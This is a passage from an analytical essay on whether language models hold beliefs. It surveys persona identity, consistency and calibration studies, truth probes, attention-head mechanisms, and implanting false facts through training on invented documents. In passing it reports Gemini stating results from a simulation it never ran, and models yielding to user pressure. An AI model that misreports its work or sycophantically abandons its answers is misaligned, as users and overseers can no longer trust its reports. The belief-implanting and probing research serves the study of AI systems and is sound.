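Beckmann and Butlin regard the instance as only one of three serious candidates, because a model's character can change completely within a conversation. Chalmers uses the name "Aura" for an entity that claims to be conscious and that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had drawn the model Qwen 3 32B into this character. Without changing the text, they altered the stored numbers for the model's own earlier words by about 15 per cent along a direction that distinguishes the usual assistant from other characters. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always answered that it was a language model. The experiment is small, preliminary and limited to one model, but it suggests that the character depends on inner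 states as well as on the words in the transcript.

Their second candidate is a persona, a stable character with its own values and traits, while it is active in one conversation. If Aura replaces the assistant, one believer replaces another. The third is a persona across every conversation in which the same model produces it. In their example, a user loses her account, starts again and coaxes Aura back. It would be natural for her to feel that she had found the same Aura, even though the new conversation contains no memory of the old one.

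On the third view, the HTTPS answers come from one believer, because the same assistant gave both. Beckmann and Butlin admit that such a believer could hold contradictory beliefs, for instance if two users told it incompatible news in separate conversations. They don't find this very troubling. People believe different things at different times because they have had different experiences, and the branches of a single mind could hold different beliefs for the same reason.

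That reply works for the news but not for HTTPS. Neither conversation gave Claude any new evidence about the protocol, so a difference in experience cannot explain the two answers. Someone who thinks the assistant is a single believer must either accept that it contradicted itself or say it had no settled view on this point.

### Whether dividing the believer is too easy

*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model and the persona. Someone defending a model against Argument A could therefore always pick a boundary that separates two conflicting answers. At the extreme, they could assign each token its own believer, which would never contradict itself but also wouldn't last long enough to say anything.

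A landlord who tells two tenants different things about the boiler is still one believer. He remembers the first tenant while he talks to the second, and a single view of the boiler explains when he books repairs and how much he sets aside for a new one. Treating him as two landlords, one for each tenant, would remove the conflict but ignore these facts. Any division of a language model into separate believers needs support from facts of this kind, not just from the conflict it removes. Goldstein and Lederman, who tie belief to predictable behaviour, also want to avoid dividing the system too finely.

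There is some independent reason to draw a boundary between conversations, since what a user tells a model in one usually doesn't reach the others. The boundary also matters for judging whether a model is honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another context may be honest in both. If one user's prompt includes a forged notice that a museum is closed on Mondays, the model may sincerely tell her the museum is closed that day and tell everyone else it is open.

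A model's apparent beliefs shift with its context far more than a person's or a dog's do. A person can also fall for a forged notice, but she can weigh it against her memory of visiting the museum last week, and she takes what she learned into her next conversation. A dog that knows where its bowl is doesn't forget because someone describes a different kitchen. Smith and colleagues compare models with animals to explain why it is so hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to models.

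Researchers can test a proposed boundary by checking whether answers agree more often inside it than across it. If a model's answers about HTTPS disagreed in 42 per cent of pairs from separate conversations but in only 5 per cent of pairs from the same one, something about the conversation would be keeping the answers consistent. The evidence is stronger if the second question builds on the first without repeating it, because the model then can't just repeat its earlier answer. If the figure were 42 per cent in both cases, dividing the model by conversation would not help explain the conflict. Smolin and Wilder propose measuring agreement between the candidates in this way, and their branching experiment is a first attempt.

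A change of character needs a similar check. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which models that convincingly played historical figures mostly kept their inner representations of what was true. Training that produced a broadly malicious character changed those representations more widely. If that is right, a model playing Harry Potter is probably not a new believer, while a deeper change of character might produce one.

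Treating each instance of a model as a separate believer also creates a problem for anyone who thinks that models have beliefs. Agreement between conversations would no longer show that one believer is coherent. The single number that predicted a model's answers to sixteen prompts would describe sixteen believers who agree because they share the same weights. But the weights would then explain much of what a belief is supposed to explain, which makes it harder to insist that beliefs exist only within a conversation.

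Some contradictions remain under any reasonable way of dividing the system into separate believers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave both iron and cobalt as answers in one reply about manganese, as the same assistant and with no new information from the user. It may have corrected itself after working through the list, but the only reason to attribute the answers to different believers would be that they conflict.

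## How consistent language models are when tested

Claude contradicted itself about manganese within one reply, but we can't tell from one transcript how often language models do this. To find out, researchers ask a model many related questions and check how consistent its answers are. They use several kinds of test, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | What a consistent model does | What else can make a model fail |
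|---|---|---|
| Rewording | gives the same answer to the same question in different words | a slight difference in meaning between the wordings |
| Negation | denies not-*p* if it affirms *p* | a habit of saying yes |
| Implication | accepts what follows from its other answers | failure to notice that it follows |
| Challenge | gives up its doubtful answers more readily than its confident ones | training that rewards agreeing with the user |
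| Confidence and choice | acts as its stated confidence recommends | caution, or a poor grasp of betting |

The last column matters because, in Argument A, conflicting answers are a sign that there is no belief behind them. But a model that says yes to nearly everything will fail the negation test whatever it believes.

### From yes and no to a degree of belief

Researchers can learn more from the probabilities behind a model's answers than from the answers alone. In the definition of credence that Hofweber and colleagues propose, *as*(*p*) is the probability that the model assents when someone asks whether *p* is the case, adding up "yes", "yeah", "indeed" and every other way of agreeing. The probability that it dissents is *ds*(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then

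*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks a model whether a museum is open on Mondays. The model assents with probability 0.66, dissents with probability 0.22, and otherwise avoids the question, for example by advising the person to check the website. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence that the museum is open is 0.66 / 0.88 = 0.75. When someone asks whether the museum is *not* open on Mondays, the model assents and dissents with probability 0.40 each, so its credence that the museum is not open is 0.5. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25.

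If the model treated these credences as fair prices, it would pay 75p for a ticket worth £1 if the museum is open, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket wins, so the model would pay £1.25 in total and get back £1. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and one can be made against anyone whose credences break the rules of probability.

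The fault may be in how the model answers rather than in what it believes. Suppose it tends to agree, which multiplies its odds of answering yes by 1.73 on every question. Credences of 0.63 that the museum is open and 0.37 that it is not, which add up to 1, would then produce the figures above. The formula can't distinguish this model from one with incoherent beliefs, because it defines credence by how the model answers. Hofweber and colleagues accept a related limit, which is that their definition wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie.

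They also don't count "I am quite sure that *p*" as a separate way of assenting. A speaker should say that only if her credence is high, so researchers need a measure of credence that doesn't already depend on how sure the model claims to be.

### Forecasts in one conversation and in several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not reason before it answers. The questions were about future events, such as whether a forthcoming Spider-Man film will score 95 per cent or more on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The researchers tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

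- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- If several outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities should add up to 1.
- An event should not be more probable than something it implies. A score of at least 95 per cent, for example, can't be more likely than a score of at least 90.

When the researchers asked the related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, Gemini's forecasts allowed a Dutch book in 10 per cent of the scenarios and Gemma's in one of the thirty. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting shared representation to keep their answers consistent across conversations.

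That is some evidence that the instance, rather than the weights, is what might have beliefs. But a model that can see its earlier forecasts can work out the last one by subtraction. If it has given Brazil a 40 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, France 30 and Germany 20, and only Italy is left, it can give Italy 10 without using anything it has learned about Italian football. The failures across conversations are also hard to interpret, because even the smallest mismatch allows a Dutch book in principle. A count of violations doesn't distinguish a model that answers 40 per cent and then 41 from one that answers 40 and then 90.

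In an earlier study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) also found that models departed from the rules of probability, and did so systematically, much as people do. When the researchers asked a model for the same probability many times, its answers varied most for middling probabilities and least for those near 0 or 1. People's answers vary in the same way. This pattern would arise if someone estimated a probability *p* by recalling *n* similar cases and counting those in which the event happened, since the variance of the estimate would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is largest when *p* is one half. These results don't support Argument A, which requires a pattern of contradiction that no believer could show, because this pattern is common among believers.

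### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model's answers are noisy reports of a stable belief, many answers together should reveal that belief even if one or two don't. Smolin and Wilder tested this with the sixteen questions described earlier, which were about patients, Werewolf players and social science experiments. They used nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and told them to reason before answering. They set the models' sampling temperature to 1, so chance could affect every answer.

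The researchers used about four fifths of each area's 500 cases to fit the formula that links the hidden number *z* to each answer. For every remaining case, they inferred *z* from the model's three reports of probability and used it to predict the model's thirteen decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. The predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers for the strongest models, and much less for weak models.

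Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, as it should have if a model had one view of a patient for placing bets and another for recommending tests. Letting the answers depend on *z* in a more flexible way did not help either.

Even a model that fits this description well will sometimes contradict itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* in the earlier formula (the model's readiness to say yes) is 2.08 and *b* (how sharply its answer depends on *z*) is 3. The model is then equally likely to recommend or refuse a test when *z* is one third. For a patient with *z* = 0.4, the probability of a recommendation is 0.70, so two runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time. For a patient with *z* = 0.1, the probability is 0.01, so two runs will almost always agree. This model contradicts itself about borderline patients while holding a steady view of how likely each one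 is to be ill. Its contradictory answers about a borderline patient are therefore poor evidence that it believes nothing about her.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the models followed instructions about when to act. The prompts set thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent, and expressed each one directly, as how much worse one error was than the other, and as a bet. The strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to switching from no to yes at the right point. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording. These models were also reluctant to bet, which the researchers point out need not be irrational, because a cautious agent may dislike bets. They suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief, though perhaps not as probabilities.

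For the strongest models, a single stated probability predicted decisions almost as well as all the other answers together. It achieved over 90 per cent of their predictive performance above chance. For example, if all the other answers together ranked 90 per cent of pairs of cases correctly and the stated probability ranked 86 per cent correctly, its share would be (86 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 90 per cent, because chance is 50 per cent. Asking a strong model how likely something is therefore seems a good way to predict its decisions about it. A weak model's stated probability predicted its decisions much less well.

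### How much the reasoning decides

The branching experiment measured how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it happens to write. For 30 cases in each area, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning per case. They then sampled five probabilities after each passage, which gave 750 answers per model in each area. Differences between passages typically accounted for about half of the variance in a model's answers about the same case.

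For example, suppose a model answers 0.30 and 0.50 after one passage about a patient, and 0.50 and 0.70 after another. The averages are 0.40 and 0.60. The variance between those averages is 0.01, and the variance around each average is also 0.01, so the choice of passage explains half of the total variance.

In another test, with 20 passages per case, the researchers again used some of a model's answers to predict others. Predictions generally improved, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same passage. But answers that followed a different passage about the same patient or player usually still had some predictive value. The weights therefore give every instance of a model similar tendencies, and each instance's reasoning then changes its answers somewhat. The experiment didn't include either GPT-5.6 model, so it is unknown whether reasoning changes the strongest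 models' answers as much.

Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence the way humans do. They also had to discard cases in which they could not read all sixteen answers automatically. That rarely mattered, but it left only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and the model may have been more confused in the discarded cases. They tested no people, so we can't tell from their results whether doctors would answer the sixteen questions more consistently.

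### Bets against stated confidence

Other researchers have found models acting against their own stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They measured each model's confidence in forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, then gave it the market's probability and $100 and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

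Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance and the market price implies 40 per cent. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents but is worth 60 cents by the model's estimate, so the model should buy it. If the market price implies 80 per cent, the model should bet *against* the event despite thinking it likely, because a ticket on the other side costs 20 cents and is worth 40. No model in the study chose the side implied by its confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time.

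A model might revise its estimate after seeing the market's figure, but that alone would not justify these bets. A model that starts at 60 per cent and moves part of the way towards a market at 80 still ends up below 80, and should still bet against the event. A more plausible excuse is that the models misunderstood how betting works. To rule this out, Pal and colleagues had them bet on a fair coin when the market put heads at 25 or 75 per cent, and all except Gemma chose the right side. However, a model that always backs the outcome it rates more likely could also pass this test, because that rule favours neither side of a fair coin. On Metaculus, the same rule would often lead it to the wrong side.

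When Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about how much extra money was worth, the direction of a model's bets stayed much the same, with a correlation of around 90 per cent. They offer two explanations for the mismatch between bets and beliefs, and think both are probably partly right. The methods for measuring confidence may miss whatever guides a model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence at all. The stability of the bets doesn't establish the first explanation, because a model following a simple rule about market prices would also bet consistently without having any view about the event.

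These findings conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they first appear to. Pal and colleagues assume a model's confidence is accurate and work out the best action from it. If a model bets only when it is much surer than it needs to be, they count many of its refusals to bet as inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder estimate each question's threshold from the model's behaviour, so they can predict the same reluctance. The first measure is more relevant to a user who needs a model to follow instructions, and the second to someone who wants to know whether a belief explains the model's behaviour.

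The two studies disagree about strong models. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence broadly increased with capability, while Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are newer. All their models also reasoned before answering, whereas Pal and colleagues took one of their measures of confidence from the probability of a bare "T" or "F". Either difference could explain some of the disagreement.

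### What a decision reveals that a stated probability leaves out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compare a model's confidence with its choices without assuming what its preferences are. The researchers asked several families of models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked what to do about the patient. If the stated probability contains all the information the model has about whether the patient has the condition, its decision should provide no further information about that.

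As an invented example, suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill and recommends treatment for 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 turn out to be ill, but only 20 of the other 100, the model's decisions separated the patients better than its probabilities did. The researchers write that such an agent must "know more than they say".

The models did have such extra information across the four medical settings taken together, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. This test alone cannot establish belief, because a model that chose at random and stated random probabilities would pass it. Yamin and colleagues therefore also required that a model's choices shift systematically as its stated probability rises.

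Preferences can also affect the result of their test. A doctor may think two patients equally likely to be ill but treat the older one because the illness would harm him more. If older patients are also ill more often than her estimates imply, her decisions will contain information about who is ill that her estimates lack, even though she reported her beliefs sincerely. Yamin and colleagues recognise that they can't distinguish such a preference from a belief by observing choices, and they count it as part of the belief. Some of the gap they found may therefore come from the models' preferences rather than from beliefs they fail to report.

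Models seem especially bad at acting on uncertainty about their own answers. In Pal and colleagues' second experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that they were told was reliable, but only if they were unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but by some measures of confidence there was almost no connection.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and not answering scores zero, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80 per cent. At 60 per cent, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they mostly kept answering even when penalties were high. The paper suggests that training and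 public rankings fail to teach models to account for risk. If so, the models may well register their doubts but have a strong habit of answering anyway, as a student used to exams with no penalty for guessing may keep guessing in one that has a penalty.

### Standing firm and giving way

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* gives a more useful standard of consistency than how often a model changes its answers. On average, a model should not give way more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model that gave way on 10 per cent of its confident answers and 30 per cent of its doubtful ones would meet this standard. So would one that gave way on 60 and 80 per cent, even though it would change its answers much more often when challenged. A model that gave way on 50 per cent of its confident answers and 20 per cent of its doubtful ones would fail.

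Pal and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their third experiment. They asked models questions about code, science, mathematics and general facts, then told them that their answers were wrong. Most models were somewhat more likely to keep their confident answers than their doubtful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so most reliably, while the two Gemini models did no better than the smaller models with published weights.

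Calibration was only weakly correlated with consistent behaviour across Pal and colleagues' three experiments. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The average correlation between calibration and consistent behaviour was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between task performance and consistent behaviour. In further tests with the smaller models, an instruction to state a confidence after each answer raised one measure of consistency by 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1. So at least some of the inconsistency depends on whether the prompt draws attention to confidence.

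The models that came to accept in conversation that Barcelona is the capital of Spain were presumably almost certain at the start that it was Madrid, so a model that gives way there will probably give way on nearly anything. A user's persistence then influences the model's answers more than its own confidence does, which counts against the idea that its first answer was a settled belief.

### Drift without a challenge

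A model's view can also change without any pressure, just because the text it is given gets longer. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, tested whether models kept the same view after the context became longer. In most tests, a model may seem inconsistent only because it cannot solve the problem. To avoid this, they wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, so a model could go wrong only by changing its choice.

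Size alone did not improve models' results on this test. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models with that training also made more logical errors. The researchers conclude that keeping a belief and appearing consistent are not always linked. This finding makes it harder to rank models by a single measure of coherence.

A model's own answers can be enough to move it. In *From Drift to Coherence*, researchers had models produce a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question and recorded how the probabilities changed. A model learns nothing about the world by answering, so the average of its possible next probabilities should equal its present one. Suppose that it gives "yes" 0.7, and that this becomes 0.9 after it writes "yes" and 0.5 after it writes "no". The average is

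0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78,

so its answers would tend to push it towards "yes" without any new evidence. The study found this kind of drift early in the series. A person who talks herself into an opinion by repeating it makes the same mistake, though it is unclear whether people drift as much when they have nothing at stake.

### Changing beliefs in the right proportion

When new evidence does arrive, coherence requires a believer to change her credences by the right amount. Suppose that a woman gives a 0.2 chance that her parcel is lost. She thinks the tracking page would fail to update with a probability of 0.8 if it were lost and 0.2 if it were not. When the page fails to update, Bayes' theorem gives a new credence of

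(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

If she now says 0.7, her new credence doesn't fit the other three numbers she gave.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the answers of GPT-4o and Claude on this kind of task with those of people who made the same judgements in a 2019 study. The people and the models all came close to following Bayes' theorem, but all departed from it measurably. The comparison favours the models, because in over 95 per cent of cases the models' numbers implied that the evidence was impossible unless the hypothesis was true. Given such numbers, the evidence should make the hypothesis certain whatever one believed before, so the models had little left to calculate.

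Filbry and colleagues set a harder problem, in which models had to identify a protein from a series of experiments. The models received every probability they needed, and the proteins were invented, so the models could not have memorised the answer. None of the five models updated its probabilities accurately when it had to answer at once, but the three that could also reason first came very close to the exact answer when they did so. When the calculation was too hard to do exactly, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and chose a suitable simulation. It came close to the correct answer when it could run the simulation as code, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported results from a simulation it had never carried out.

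Size also appears to help. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable models without assistant training update more coherently than smaller ones. Samanta and colleagues (2026) found in *BayesBench* that larger models also got better at gathering evidence over several turns, but did not reliably use what they had inferred when they predicted an outcome. This should trouble representationalists more than a wrong numerical estimate would, because they expect beliefs to lead to new conclusions.

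Not following Bayes' theorem can sometimes make a model more accurate. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from a Bayesian update. Some methods came close, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. The researchers infer that the models' starting probabilities described the world poorly, so calculating correctly from them led to worse answers.

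The woman with the parcel could be in the same position. If she overestimated how often tracking pages fail when nothing is wrong, 0.7 may be closer to the truth than the 0.5 that follows from her own figures. Her answer is incoherent, but it may reflect something she has learned about parcels and cannot put into numbers. A model's incoherent answer could have the same source, in which case it would not be evidence that the model has no view.

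## What is found inside a model when its answers conflict

Conflicting answers, like Claude's about cobalt, could come from one inner state, from several or from none, and each explanation predicts something different about the inside of the model. Suppose a model writes in one conversation that penguins cannot fly and in another that they can:

- If a single state marks "Penguins can fly" as false, researchers should find it before both answers, and changing it should tend to change both.
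- If each answer has its own unconnected state, researchers should be able to change one answer and leave the other as it was.
- If the model has only habits of wording, anything that looks like a state tracking whether penguins can fly should turn out to track something else, such as grammar.

Psychologists can observe much of people's behaviour but little of what happens in their brains. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the position is nearly reversed with language models. Researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them and run the model again from the same starting point. Economists sometimes pay people for accurate forecasts to get them to report their credences honestly, but researchers can't pay a model and have little reason to think it would care about money.

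### How a probe works

As a model processes a sentence, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at each of many layers. A probe is a small separate program whose only input is one of these lists and whose output is a number between 0 and 1. To train one, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and take the list for the last word from a late layer. They use the last word because, in these models, each list can reflect only the text up to that point.

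In the simplest kind of probe, the output is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *c*)),

where *h* is the list, *w* gives a weight to each number in it, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum, and *c* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *c* until the output is close to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. Suppose that the lists had only two numbers, that *w* was (1, −0.5) and that *c* was 0. A sentence with the list (2, 1) would have a weighted sum of 1.5 and an output of 0.82, and one with the list (−1, 1) would have a sum of −1.5 and an output of 0.18. The weights thus pick out a direction, and the further a sentence's list lies along it, the more confidently the probe labels the sentence true.

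A probe is informative only if it also works on sentences outside its training set. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried somewhat more complicated probes on about 6,000 statements in six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained the probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. The probes did fairly well, so it looked as if the model contained a general marker of truth.

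### What the early probes had learned

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of them that the probes classified correctly at one late layer.

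| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82 | 37 | 57 |
| Companies | 77 | 46 | 63 |

Even the probes in the last column did poorly, although their training data included the original versions of the test statements. A probe that did not respond to the word "doesn't" would have scored about 18 per cent on the negated facts, because it would have misjudged the negation of every statement it had judged correctly. The probes' score of 37 per cent lies between that and guessing. They were apparently detecting some feature that tracks truth in simple positive sentences but not elsewhere.

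Image classifiers can fail in the same way. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. Truth is harder to isolate, because researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Nearly all the true ones are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected widespread belief would score well on these sentences but fail on popular myths.

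Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. They trained a probe on pairs consisting of a sentence *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and penalised it by

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²,

where *p* is the probe's output. The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as coherence requires. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. It also pushes the outputs to extremes: outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001. The outputs are therefore not the model's credences, even if the probe has found its beliefs.

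Burns and colleagues' method often classified over 80 per cent of sentences correctly, slightly more than the models did when asked directly. This seemed to support the idea that models have a stable inner view and sometimes express it badly. But when Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations, accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest score the method allows. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe satisfied the coherence requirement almost perfectly by detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues had adjusted the lists to prevent this, but the same adjustment didn't work for Levinstein and Herrmann. Their sentences were much shorter than the film reviews and other texts in the original study, so the two results don't strictly contradict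 each other.

A better adjustment might hide the word "not", but the problem is more general. The probability that a sentence is *true and widely believed* and the probability that it is *not both* also add up to 1. The same is true of countless other properties, and a probe that tracked any of them could be perfectly coherent.

These failures are only weak evidence that models have no beliefs. They show that the probes measured the wrong thing, which could happen under any of the three explanations of the penguin answers.

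### Four standards for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein drew up their four standards partly in response to these failures. Each is a matter of degree.

| Standard | An inner state that passes | An inner state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | marks "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true and "Rome is the name of a country" as false | marks both as true |
| Coherence | treats "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" alike | marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false |
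| Uniformity | marks truths about cities and truths about plants in the same way | works for comparing numbers but not for locating cities |
| Use | affects advice: if researchers push "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model recommends a newspaper in the rain | can be pushed either way without changing what the model recommends |

The standards are meant to work together. Azaria and Mitchell selected for accuracy and Burns and colleagues for coherence, but neither standard was enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare testing for accuracy to interpreting a foreign speaker, where one starts with simple topics like whether it is raining before moving to harder ones like monetary policy.

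Uniformity is the most questionable of the four. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative sentences. If a model stores the two separately, it might accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single inner representation of belief. They admit that they include uniformity partly for practical reasons, because researchers can't use a state that they have to find afresh for every subject. That is a good reason for researchers to want uniformity, but it seems a poor reason to deny that a model without it has beliefs. We say that people have beliefs about both football and chemistry without checking whether their brains store the two in the same way.

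Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. The title refers to attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the output of single heads and on the main stream of numbers that runs through the layers. Then they shifted the models' activity along the directions the probes had found.

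Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, as the standard of use requires. When the researchers trained probes on varied data, they found directions that held across subjects. They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by moving probes between datasets, and found that it was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard think they support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does.

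The result on use is the best evidence here that models have more than habits of wording, because changing a by-product of grammar should not reliably change behaviour in the right direction. The moderate coherence score is harder to interpret. Some of the conflict in models' answers may already exist in their inner states, which would count against a single consistent belief behind every answer. But an imprecise probe would also give conflicting readings of a coherent state.

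### Bananas and books

Anthropic researchers have found one source of possible conflict without using probes. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, described the finding to *MIT Technology Review* in January 2026. He compared asking what a model really thinks to asking what a book really thinks when it praises pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, to which he answered "It's a book!"

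In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, they found attention heads that responded when the colour suited a banana and led towards "yes", which they call concordance heads, and others that responded when it did not and led towards "no", which they call discordance heads.

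To test whether these heads affected the answer, the researchers weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red" in the signals they received, without changing the question. The answer changed from "yes" to "no". Changing a "no" to a "yes" took a larger change to the signals, perhaps because several heads each check a different aspect of a statement and every check has to pass for the model to answer "yes".

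The same heads helped to judge whether 18 + 5 = 23. They seem to have relied on the model's ability to recognise numbers five apart, again without clear signs that the model had first worked out the sum. People also check answers without calculating them. They can see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 because that number is far too big and is odd.

The Decoder adds that the two mechanisms for bananas "aren't connected to each other". This claim goes further than the research, which Kamath and colleagues describe as preliminary. Both groups of heads use the same internal features for bananas and colours, and a link between recalling a colour and checking it may still exist even though the researchers didn't find one. The model also didn't contradict itself in these examples.

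Separate mechanisms in a model can produce conflicting answers, however. *The Validation Gap* (2025) found that four small models could do arithmetic but failed to validate it. Similar attention heads in these models responded to whether the result of a sum matched the final answer in a worked solution. This check misses an error when the same wrong number appears in both places. Altering a few of these heads made all four models significantly better at detecting such errors. A model might therefore calculate that 7 + 8 = 15 and still approve a solution that gives 16 in both places. That would be a real conflict between its answers, but a faulty check explains it better than a second belief about the sum.

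Batson's comparison is right that nothing has to make a model's answers agree, just as nothing has to make two pages of a book agree. But a model computes an answer to each new question, whereas a book's pages are already written. A book that doesn't mention 18 + 5 contains no answer to whether it makes 23, and crossing out "yellow" on one page doesn't change the others. In Claude, however, a few heads took part in judging both fruit and sums, and changing the signals to them changed the verdict. Separate mechanisms may therefore share the information that a belief would need, even if no central process compares their results.

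### Changing one fact and watching the rest

If a model were like a book, implanting a false claim would change only the answers that state it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The paper compared three ways of implanting a claim: putting it in the prompt, editing the parts of the model associated with it, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treat the claim as true.

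The researchers then set tasks that didn't mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models trained on the documents usually gave answers that fitted the false temperature, as did models given the claim in their prompt. Direct editing did much worse, often implanting one consequence of a claim and leaving the others unchanged.

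This is good evidence that a single change can affect many answers, though the content of the documents contributed to the effect. They described a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications, so a model might have read about hot bakeries instead of inferring them. When the researchers trained models only on paraphrases of the description, the claims had less effect on other answers.

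When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false claim, whereas trained models mostly kept it. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns, and the trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to trained models. In one case, a trained model noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

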